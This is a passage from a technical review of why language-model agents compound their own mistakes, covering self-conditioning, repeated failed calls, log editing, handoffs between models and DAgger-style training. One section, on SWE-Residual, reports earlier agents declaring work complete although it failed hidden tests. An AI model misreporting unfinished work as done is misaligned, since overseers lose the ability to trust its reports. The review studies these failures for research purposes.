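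The prompt lists the links of a graph in random order. Several arms lead out from a central node, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Suppose the arms from node 4 are 4–8–2–7, 4–9–1–3 and 4–5–10–6, and the goal is 7. The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. Once the model has the correct prefix "4, 8", it only has to find the link that starts at 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Only the choice between 8, 9 and 5 requires looking ahead to the goal. Because the model can predict all the later nodes with the cheat, it learns nothing from them about how a whole arm connects the start to the goal, and it has only one token per example from which to learn the hard choice.

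GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture, both failed. Given correct prefixes, they got every later node right, but they picked the arm at random, even when there were only two. Exposure bias can't explain this failure, because the model chooses the arm before it has written any nodes that could be wrong. The task became trivial when the model had to write the arm backwards from the goal.

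It is less clear how much of this failure teacher forcing causes. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with smaller models, but found that it persisted when the model had to predict only the first node of the arm, which left no later nodes to predict by a shortcut. Models trained with teacher forcing also succeeded in every run, with two to five arms, when the prompt stated the goal first and kept the links of each arm together and in order. The failure therefore depends heavily on how the prompt presents the graph.

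*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a model that never learns a hard token, gets it wrong when generating text, and then makes further errors because it has to continue from the wrong token. Exposure bias explains at most the further errors.

This bears directly on the wrong file at step 12. Once an expert has opened the right tax.py, many of the later commands follow from what is on the screen. An agent trained on such demonstrations could predict nearly all of them correctly and still be guessing at the one decision that required understanding the repository. Its average error would look excellent. Reinforcement learning might then teach it to choose the right file, and we could easily mistake the improvement for a cure of exposure bias. (An agent does have one advantage over the graph models, which is that it can often open both files before it commits to either.)

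### From text to agents

Open-ended text has many acceptable continuations, so after a few dozen sensible words it hardly matters that the earlier ones were garbled. A wrong edit to a file continues to matter. In the self-recovery that He and colleagues found, the model returns to normal-sounding prose. An agent has to return to a course that can still succeed, and the Moth City example would not meet that standard.

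These effect sizes can't be applied directly to agents, but they give a sense of scale. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of a fatal mistake at each step on expert states, and therefore completes half of all 69-step tasks. If its own states raised that risk by 2%, to 1.02%, in line with He and colleagues' results, it would complete 49%. If they raised it by 39%, to 1.39%, like the excess Arora and colleagues found for plain sampling, it would complete 38%. The one-point loss would be almost impossible to detect on a typical benchmark, and even the 12-point loss would account for only a modest part of the failures.

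Exposure bias could well affect agents more than this. Their prefixes are often hundreds of times longer than those in He and colleagues' experiment, and many of their tasks involve unfamiliar code or websites, where Wang and Sennrich's results suggest that a model relies too heavily on what it has already written. On the other hand, the main experiments used small models trained by teacher forcing alone, with no reinforcement learning to train them on their own output. If such models can still continue their own prose well, then teacher forcing doesn't make a model fail whenever it continues from its own output.

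The prefix-swapping test is useful for agents too, but He and colleagues' warning about reference answers matters even more there. If a researcher replaces an agent's first thirty steps with an expert's, the agent gets a cleaner history but also thirty steps of finished work, so it would do better even if it had no exposure bias. A fair comparison has to hold the remaining work constant, for example by having the expert continue from the agent's own state to see how much of the lost progress can still be recovered.

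## Do agents make more mistakes because they can see their earlier ones?

Agents do make more mistakes when they can see their earlier ones, in experiments where those mistakes have no effect except to remain in the text. The drop in accuracy ranges from a few percentage points to most of a model's accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and measured it with a task in which earlier answers never change the work that remains. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's value to a running total and replies with the result. The user supplies the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was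 wrong.

Sinha and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. All but the smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, whereas a model with a steady 99% accuracy would have about a 50% chance of completing 69. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, so the half-life formula's assumption of a constant error rate doesn't hold here.

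Longer conversations contain both more text and more mistakes. To separate the effects of the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with totals of their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier total was right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Length affected larger models much less. The largest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

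Two remedies had mixed results. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it was shown only the most recent turns, and it did better the fewer turns it saw. But this shortens the context as well as removing mistakes, and it works here only because the last total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their previous total before each reply helped the Gemma models at first, until the checks filled their context and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking gained almost nothing from the checks and sometimes made arithmetic errors in them.

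### Models that think first

Thinking, in which a model writes a long stretch of reasoning before each reply, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Gemma models that only wrote out their sums step by step still did worse after a history with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught the Qwen3 models to aim for success instead of continuing the text. They also point out that the software deletes old reasoning from the history, and that the models' reasoning never referred to their earlier answers.

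These models may therefore have avoided the effect by ignoring their earlier totals and adding up all the words again. The scoring rule doesn't quite fit this explanation, since it would count a correct total after a wrong one as a wrong step, so what the models did is uncertain. An agent on a long task can rarely ignore its log, because the log may be its only record of what it has tried.

Thinking models that do read earlier mistakes are less robust. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them one or two wrong solutions written by other models and told them to check each solution before writing their own. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of these puzzles when shown no wrong solutions, 43% when shown one and 25% when shown two. Its answers also resembled the wrong ones in structure. On most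 tasks, accuracy stayed well below the original level even when the models were told that the solution was wrong.

In the same study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 6 points, although Cheng and colleagues tested them only on small sets of competition maths problems. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on a different test. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested it, along with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 43 problems about shapes and their intersections. Wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns reduced accuracy by 37% on average, and a wrong suggestion from the user reduced it by 39%.

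Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost no more than 8 points in Cheng and colleagues' study. Cheng and colleagues instructed it to check the earlier solution, whereas Nam and colleagues gave no such instruction and limited its thinking to 2,048 tokens. So the harm probably depends a good deal on how long a model thinks and whether anything prompts it to check what it reads. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures may overstate the problem for the best current agents.

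### Hard tasks produce more errors

It is harder to say how often this happens to agents at work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and looked for runs in which the agent repeated its mistakes until the attempt failed. They estimate about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, resemble self-conditioning. Their estimates were 48% for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 33% for WebShop, a simulated online shop.

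These percentages are weak evidence because they come only from failed runs and rest on an annotator's explanation of what went wrong. An agent that can't find a product because it misunderstood the request will also reword its search repeatedly, so repetition may be a result of being stuck, not the cause. Sinha and colleagues warn that which steps are correct in such tasks is often a matter of opinion.

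In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly. They first let Qwen3-8B play ALFWorld and calculated what share of each log was failed actions and the resulting error messages. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions or error messages in the log, but in only 6.7% of runs where these made up at least 40% of it.

A gap like this can appear even if error messages do no harm at all. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent completes 50% of the easy ones and makes an error in 10% of its attempts. It completes 5% of the hard ones and makes an error in 60% of its attempts. Within each group, an error makes no difference to the chance of success. In 200 runs, 100 of each kind, we would then see:

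| | Easy runs | Hard runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error in the log | 90 | 40 | 45 + 2 = 47 of 130 | 36% |
| An error in the log | 10 | 60 | 5 + 3 = 8 of 70 | 11% |

Runs with errors do much worse because most of them are attempts at hard tasks. Difficulty is a confounder, since it affects both whether a run contains errors and whether it succeeds. In ALFWorld, failure also produces error messages, because a successful run ends as soon as the task is done, while an unsuccessful one continues to the 20-turn limit, leaving more time for errors.

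To get around both problems, Wang and colleagues stopped runs partway through and inserted one, two or three failed actions with their error messages. The state of the game and the number of remaining moves stayed the same. In a parallel set of runs, they inserted the same number of neutral turns of the same length. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, first for insertions a quarter of the way through a run and then for insertions halfway through:

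| Inserted turns | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | −3.8 / −2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | −1.9 / −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | −2.6 / −2.9 |

A fair comparison reduces the raw gap of 33 points to between 1.9 and 3.8 points. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the worst logs contain more errors than the three inserted turns. But if each visible mistake made the next one more likely, we would expect the difference to grow steadily from one failure to three, and it did not. With two or three inserted turns, the neutral text accounted for at least half of the damage.

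Deleting failures had a larger effect. Success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points when Wang and colleagues removed the latest failed action from a log, and by 13.6 to 20.0 points when they removed the latest two. But deletion also shortens the log, which could explain some of the gain. The second comparison could also include only runs with at least two failures. Many of those agents may already have been repeating the same actions, in which case deletion would help them more than it would help a typical agent.

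Wang and colleagues also trained agents to make fewer failed calls. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the outcome, so a successful run with ten failed calls earns as much as a clean one. Their method compares several attempts at the same task and calculates two scores for each attempt. One measures how its success compares with the group average, and the other does the same for the share of its calls that could be executed. Training then uses a weighted average:

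training signal = (1 − λ) × success score + λ × valid-call score

In ALFWorld, with λ = 0.17, this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 31.2% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 41.2%, and reduced error text from 8.7% to 2.8% of the average log. Across six combinations of model and environment, the success rate rose by between 3.3 and 10.0 percentage points.

Cleaner logs explain at most part of the improvement. The share of ALFWorld runs with at least one error fell only from 18.3% to 15.8%. We calculate from the published success rates that error-free runs contributed about 5.6 of the 10 points. In those runs the agent had no earlier mistakes to see under either kind of training, so most of their improvement must have another cause. The agent probably learned more about which actions are possible, which helps whether or not its failures remain visible.

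### Making the same failed call again

In a cruder version of the problem, which developers know well, an agent makes a call, receives an error message and makes exactly the same call again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models worked in a simulated office with tools for tasks such as finding contacts and creating calendar entries. At a fixed point in each task, Gumaan calculated the probability of a particular faulty call relative to three alternatives. It was 6% before the attempt and 54% after the call and its error message had entered the log.

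When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been recorded, 83% of the increase remained, so most of the effect comes from the text of the call being there to copy rather than from a failure to read the error message. Detailed error messages worked no better than short ones, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability almost unchanged. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase.

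Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself under different conditions:

| What follows a failed call | Failed actions that repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The log keeps the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| The log describes the failure without the call | 16% | 33% |
| The log keeps both, and software blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |
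| The software deletes the failure from the log | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failures made repetition far worse because this agent always chose the most probable action. Once a failure was deleted, the agent was in exactly the same situation as before the bad call, so it made the call again. An agent that chose its actions partly at random would have had some chance of trying something else. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the deleted failures may have been further back, with other actions after them, so deleting them might not have returned the agent to the same situation.

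Surprisingly, blocking repeats eliminated most of them but didn't help the agent solve any more tasks. The instruction not to repeat had no clear effect on repetition, yet the agent solved four more tasks, and Gumaan leaves open why. For this model, repetition seems to have been mostly a symptom of failing to find the right action. The model is also tiny by current standards. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and Gumaan declines to predict what happens at the sizes developers use for serious work.

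### The same mistake under another name

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's response to a mistake depends only on the text or also on who appears to have written it. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they presented the identical claim as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory.

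Qwen2.5-72B pointed out the error in 17% of maths problems when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 70% when it also appeared as a memory entry. Repeating the erroneous claim within the model's own reasoning added only about 7 points, so repetition can't explain much of the difference. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one change of label clearly improved detection, by 23 to 93 points. Two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20B and DeepSeek-R1, gained little or nothing because they already caught most of the errors, but a third, Qwen3-30B, went from 53% to 83% with the memory label.

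The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and changing the label made no statistically significant difference to their final answers. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-72B was given maths problems it had already solved correctly. It adopted a false claim planted in its own reasoning 83% of the time, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from elsewhere. The two tests' results are hard to reconcile, and with 30 problems in each condition, neither is precise.

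Chen and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from instruction tuning, which gives models a lot of practice responding to other people's statements and very little rejecting their own. If they are right, this is close to exposure bias, because the model has rarely had to deal with even an ordinary false claim in its own earlier output.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A model might also trust its own earlier actions because the actions in its training data revealed what an expert knew. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on records of this expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it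 picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

The same mistake can make a model persist after failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert without knowing the best machine should learn only from the payouts. If it treats its own choices as if the expert had made them, each choice also counts as evidence. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Its odds that machine 3 is the best one, compared with any particular other machine, change by a factor of

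(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 6 × 1/3 = 2

After the loss, the odds double when they should fall to a third, because the choice itself raises them more than the loss lowers them. In one simulated run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best.

A coding agent could make this mistake with the two copies of tax.py. The experts in its training data had usually checked which file the program loads before editing, sometimes in ways the recording doesn't show, so their edit to a file is good evidence that it is the right one. When the agent edits the old copy on a guess, it treats its own edit as the same kind of evidence and carries on as though someone had checked. Clear feedback limits the damage. If the program printed the path of the file it had loaded, the agent would have much less reason to rely on its earlier choice.

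### Is this exposure bias?

As in the tax example, there are two main explanations for why visible mistakes lead to more mistakes. Either the history is unfamiliar to the model, or the model is continuing a pattern, as it might follow nine wrong sums with a wrong tenth. More training on ordinary text should weaken the effect if the cause is unfamiliarity, but might strengthen it if the model is continuing a pattern.

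Ortega and colleagues' model fits the second account in one respect, because it predicts the expert's behaviour perfectly and its history may look ordinary. They distinguish its problem from the one DAgger was designed to solve. If all the relevant information were visible, a learner that could predict the expert exactly would gain little from DAgger. But when the expert knows something the learner can't see, the learner misreads its own actions however much data it has. Their remedy still looks much like DAgger, with an expert who knows the hidden facts.

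The loss can therefore meet the definition of exposure bias without any unfamiliar states. It arises because the model learned from histories that others wrote, and training the model on its own histories with an expert's answers removes it. But it doesn't fit the usual explanation, in which the learner fails because it reaches states the expert never visited.

If a model errs because its earlier mistakes make the text unfamiliar, it should make errors of all sorts, whereas a model that continues a pattern should repeat the particular error it has seen. Nam and colleagues gave seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters a set of difficult science questions with four options each, and planted a randomly chosen wrong option in the earlier turns. If the planted answers had no influence, about a third of the models' wrong answers would match them by chance. After five such turns, between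 65% and 94% did. Most of these errors look like copying, and the models might never have given the copied answers themselves. Gumaan's result also suggests copying, since the text of the failed call mattered much more than being told that it had failed.

The evidence on model size is less consistent. Sinha and colleagues found that size did not protect models from the effects of their earlier errors. This favours the second account, because larger models have seen more kinds of text and should cope better with unfamiliar histories. Among the much smaller models Gumaan studied, however, the larger ones were less prone to repeat a failed call.

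Wang and colleagues' neutral turns are the best evidence that unfamiliarity matters too. They lowered the agent's score by up to 5.9 points, even though they contained no failures for it to copy. But greater length may explain that drop just as well.

Training offers another way to test the accounts. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions about people's beliefs and intentions, and compared ordinary training with a version that planted wrong answers in the prompts. With three wrong answers in the history, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after ordinary training and 69.5% after training with planted errors. So reinforcement learning does not fix the problem if the model never practises with mistakes in its prompts. But this practice did not reliably make models better at correcting their own answers over several attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that self-correction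 also requires a model to solve a problem it has just failed to solve, which is a different skill from ignoring a wrong answer.

A cleaner experiment would vary correctness and familiarity separately, as with the odd but error-free history in the tax example. In the running-total task, a researcher could compare histories with correct and wrong totals, each written in both the usual format and an odd one, such as Roman numerals. None of the experiments described here covers all four combinations. Their mistakes also exist only as text, whereas a real agent's mistakes can cause damage that editing the log won't repair.

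## How much of the harm lies in the world and not in the history?

The share of the harm that lies in the world varies a lot. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model take over unfinished coding tasks from a weaker one. The weaker model's file changes accounted for about two thirds of the resulting loss in one pair of models and a quarter in another, and its history accounted for the rest. But some harm in the world can be repaired, which matters for exposure bias.

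If an expert who took over would also fail, as with the overwritten table of tax rates, exposure bias can't explain the failure. We can therefore measure the damage from a mistake by how much worse an expert would do after it, as the recoverability term u does in imitation learning theory. Suppose a mistake lowers an agent's chance of success from 60% to 20%, while an expert would succeed 90% of the time if they took over just before the mistake and 80% if they took over just after it. The mistake lowers the expert's chance by 10 points and the agent's by 40, so roughly 30 of the agent's 40 points come from its failure to recover. Exposure bias could explain those 30 points, but so could copying or a lack of skill.

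### Editing the log of a frozen agent

Pakhomov and colleagues used frozen-state experiments to separate the effects of the history from those of the world. They saved each agent's history and the exact state of its data so they could start many continuations from the same point.

Their first benchmark, AgentCE-Bench, gives the agent a grid to fill in, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square. The agent uses tools to find out what belongs in the hidden squares. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 states, each about two thirds of the way through a task, in which an agent had entered a wrong value. That value stayed in the grid in all four conditions, and only the history differed. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished squares, counting wrongly filled ones, that were correct at the end:

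| History | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a neutral note with no information about the task | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten so that the agent seems to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

A system might produce something like the rewritten history if it tidied up an agent's log to save space or remove distractions. The rewritten history shows the right answer, so a model that copied what it saw should have done better with it than with the unedited history, which shows the wrong answer. The model actually did 6.4 points worse. An obvious explanation for part of the loss is that the model had no reason to return to a square recorded as finished. But that square accounted for only 2.3 points, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the 4.1 points lost on the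 other squares.

The truthful note helped mainly because it contained the correct value. In a separate run of the experiment, a note with only that value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited history, while the full note raised it by 16.5. A warning that the value was wrong, without the correct one, had no clear effect.

The second experiment also changed the world. On AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after its first successful change to an app's data. They either kept the change or undid it. Independently, they either kept the message confirming success or replaced it with an error message stating that no data had changed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from 65 such points, twice in each condition. These are the shares of tasks they completed:

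| | Log reports success | Log reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change is present | 49% | 38% |

The missing change lowered scores by only about 3 points when the log was accurate, because the agent could make the change again, but by 20 points when the log still showed success. In the tasks where the change had successfully added a database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added the record again in 51% of runs after a false error message, compared with 4% after a true confirmation.

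Little of this looks like exposure bias. A person who received a false confirmation would probably skip the step too, unless they had some reason to check. The experiment does show that a repairable fault in the world can become serious if the history hides it.

Pakhomov and colleagues created the disagreement on AppWorld themselves. In the original runs, all 72 successful changes had taken effect. The two messages also differ in content as well as truth, because only the error message explicitly states whether any data changed. The combined effect of log and world was clear in six of the eight models they eventually tested on AppWorld, but it was much smaller in a similar experiment on the grid task, at 4 points instead of 27.

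Every model except GPT-5.5 on AppWorld continued another model's history, so the results may not carry over to agents that read their own. On the grid task, 71% of runs reached the 24-step limit, and the cutoff could account for some of the differences. It can't explain all of them, because the gap between the effects of the truthful note and the rewritten history was already 26 points after six steps, when almost all runs were still going. The gap had narrowed to 22 points by the end.

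If the history and the world have to agree, repairing both should work better than repairing one. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. The plain agent completed 67.9% of tasks. Giving it written lessons from its mistakes, without undoing the mistakes, raised this to 70.5%. Returning the game and the log to an earlier point, without the lessons, gave 69.4%. Doing both gave 76.8%, a gain more than twice the other two combined, although the two smaller gains could be due to chance.

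*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of continuing engineering tasks after a failed check. Agents that carried on from their current state stopped improving earliest, even though they got feedback on the first requirement they had failed to meet. Agents did best when they could restore an earlier state of both files and history and keep a summary of what had gone wrong.

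### Building on earlier repairs

On AppWorld, repeating one step was often enough to correct the state of the world. In a code repository, later work may depend on an earlier mistake in ways that are hard to see. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) assembled 100 chains of related bugs, most of them three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

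In one condition, they reset the repository before each bug and applied the developers' own fixes for the earlier ones. In the other, the agent started each bug with a fresh conversation, but in the repository that it had itself modified. The average success rate per bug was 58.9% after a reset and 36.5% without one. GPT-5.5's results show how the gap opened up along the chain:

| | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
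|---|---|---|---|
| Repository reset to a correct state | 61% | 70% | 76% |
| Repository with the agent's own earlier work | 63% | 41% | 28% |

The later bugs were therefore no harder in themselves. When the agents also kept their conversation from the earlier bugs, average success was 36.9%, about the same as without it. GPT-5.5 gained almost 5 points from the old conversation, and the other models gained little or nothing. So nearly all of the loss in this benchmark came from the repository rather than the conversation.

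Jin and colleagues attributed a failure on a later bug to inherited state if the same model fixed that bug after a reset. In the simplest of their three agent set-ups, 318 of 663 failures (48%) met this definition. A failure could meet it by luck if the model fixes that bug only some of the time, but luck probably didn't inflate the figure much. On the third bug, agents in this set-up failed 72% of the time in their own repository and about 32% of the time after a reset, so the failure rate was about 55% lower after a reset. Jin and colleagues attributed a similar share of the failures on that bug, 52%, to inherited state.

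It is less clear that the agents had done anything an expert would have avoided. When Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to a single file, the earlier fix had usually changed too little, and had changed too much only about one time in ten. In one chain, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. A later test failed because it relied on the missing changes. A careful programmer with the same report might have left them out too, and an expert who took over at the later bug without knowing about the omission might also have failed the test. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a small portion of failures may come from requirements that nobody could have inferred. The 22-point gap therefore includes both failures that exposure bias might explain and failures that it can't. Separating them would require an expert to work from the same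 repositories.

### When a stronger model takes over

A stronger model is an imperfect substitute for that expert. Ganz and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 take over from Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-5.6 Luna, at seven points in the first half of a typical run. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software issues. The stronger model always inherited the edited files, along with either the full history or only a message that another agent had worked on the task.

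| | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model finishes alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Stronger model inherits files and history | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model inherits only the files | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model does the whole task | 79.2% | 83.7% |

Opus scored 10 points lower when it took over both files and history than when it did the whole task. Removing the history recovered 3.2 of those points, leaving 6.8 for the files. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points lower, with 12.2 due to the history and 4 to the files. These splits are rough because the models ran only once per task in each condition. The history's share is also a net figure, because a log contains useful findings as well as mistakes.

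The 6.8 and 4 points are better read as an upper bound on the irreparable damage than as an estimate of it, because the stronger model could have reversed the edits and apparently didn't always do so. With only the files, its solve rate was still 12 and 21 points higher than the weaker model's alone, so many of the weaker model's failures were avoidable at the handover. This doesn't show that exposure bias caused those failures, because the stronger model is better at the tasks from any starting point.

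An inherited history can also help. When Opus, the stronger model, started the tasks and Haiku finished them, Haiku solved 65.6% with Opus's files and history and 60.9% with the files only. It solved 54.6% when it did everything itself. The GPT pair's results followed the same order. Haiku's improvement after Opus's prefix isn't a fair test of exposure bias, because Haiku also inherited finished work and Opus's findings about the bug. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) found that logs and notes from an interrupted agent mainly saved its successor effort. They reduced the median number of agent events by 20–59%, but had smaller and less consistent effects on how many tasks the successor solved.

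The takeovers were harder when the first agent had already failed. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models inherited failed attempts by the much weaker gpt-4o-mini at tasks in a computer terminal. They succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark. Some of that drop may be due to selection, because the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average. Success fell even when the models inherited only the machine as gpt-4o-mini had left it. It fell further when they also received a summary of the failed attempt, and it was lowest when they received the full history.

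### Repairable damage that nobody repairs

More recent models have trouble even when they inherit no history. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected work that an earlier agent had declared complete although it failed hidden tests. They gave five models the original request and the files, with no log and no hint that anything was wrong. On the coding tasks, GPT-6 Sol succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 66% when it started the same tasks from scratch. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 72% to 20%. The smallest drop among the five models was 21 percentage points.

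An agent could always undo the damage in these repositories by discarding the earlier changes and starting again, but no agent ever did. The models were also capable of the missing work. They passed 73–88% of the tests that the inherited work failed when they started from scratch, but only 14–48% when they started from that work. If we counted every loss that disappears after a reset as damage to the world, we would include this whole loss, even though a competent programmer who distrusted the earlier work could have avoided it.

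It is less clear whether this is exposure bias. Demonstrations may rarely start from finished but faulty work, so the states could well be unfamiliar to the agents. But the agents' behaviour suggests misplaced trust more than confusion. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the inherited code, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted after 43 steps without changing a file. Its submission failed 11 hidden tests, all of which it passed when it started from scratch. Leaving a colleague's apparently finished work alone is also a fairly sensible habit. Li, Liu and colleagues didn't give the same repositories to human programmers, so we don't know how many would have spotted the problem.

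### Failing before the first edit

An agent can also go wrong while the world is still intact. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, all on tasks that the model solved in two to six of eight attempts. The researchers restored the files and the history to many points in each run, let the agent continue repeatedly from each one, and recorded how often it succeeded.

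In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit to a file. In one run it came at step 6, when a file search led the agent to the wrong class. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before that step and in none of 32 started after it. It had not yet changed any code, so an expert taking over would have lost only a few steps.

The exact location of these drops is uncertain. In simulations, the method identified the right step only 28% of the time, and in 30 of the 47 runs the loss was spread over many steps. The restarts give more direct evidence. For 30 of the runs, Shen and colleagues chose an early point, at step 7 on average, where a new attempt looked more promising than continuing. New attempts limited to the remaining steps succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. Since an agent has usually changed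 little in its environment by step 7, most of that gain probably came from dropping the history.

At such a point, the agent loses a correct idea of where the bug is. It usually makes this mistake in an ordinary state, as with the wrong tax.py, so exposure bias can explain at most why it doesn't correct the mistake later. Shen and colleagues also measured how soon the agent became unable to recover. From a median of six steps after the largest drop, they could be statistically confident that its chance of success was below 15%. But this result applies only to Qwen3.6-27B with the steps it had left, and a stronger model might still have finished the task from there.

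## Does training agents on their own states fix long tasks?

Training agents on their own states helps a little. In three studies of coding agents, it raised success rates by half a point to six points over plain imitation. There is hardly any evidence on whether agents gain more on longer tasks, as they should if exposure bias is why they fail on them.

That prediction is also a weak test of exposure bias, because any training that makes an agent more reliable helps more on longer tasks, up to a point. Suppose training cuts the risk of a fatal mistake from 1% to 0.8% at every step. The success rate then rises by about 2 points on 10-step tasks, 7 points on 69-step tasks and 4 points on 300-step tasks, where most runs fail either way. Exposure bias plays no part in this example. If exposure bias is the cause, training on the agent's own states should make little difference while the history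 still looks like an expert's, and a large difference once the agent has gone wrong. A good test therefore has to compare the effect of training before and after the agent goes wrong, as well as across task lengths.

### DAgger with a language model as the teacher

Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to coding agents. The students were two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. At each turn, the software randomly chose whether to execute the student's action or the teacher's. The student learned to predict the teacher's action in both cases, as in the original DAgger. The software executed the teacher's action on every turn in the first of five rounds, on 80% of turns in the second and on 60% in the other three.

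So the training states were only partly the student's own. With a 40% chance at each turn, the student would take the next ten turns in a row about once in 10,000 tries, whereas in use it takes every turn. These are the success rates on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Plain imitation | 22.9% | 23.4% |
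| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger's headline gains of 3.9 and 3.6 points are over on-policy distillation, which also trains on the student's own states. Over plain imitation, DAgger gained 4.4 and 6.4 points, while on-policy distillation gained only 0.5 and 2.8. If training on the student's own states were all that mattered, on-policy distillation should have beaten DAgger, because the student took every turn. Li and colleagues think it did worse because weak students ruin many runs early on, so the teacher's feedback goes to runs that can no longer succeed.

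More data could explain part of DAgger's advantage. The imitation baseline learned from 684 runs, because Li and colleagues kept only those in which the teacher's patch passed the tests. DAgger collected 2,560 runs and kept all that ended in a valid submission, so it could also learn from tasks that the teacher had failed. When they compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples for the 4B student, DAgger still did better. It reached 26% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while imitation peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. That is a difference of six or seven tasks. Imitation also saw less variety if it reached the larger sample counts by repeating its 684 runs.

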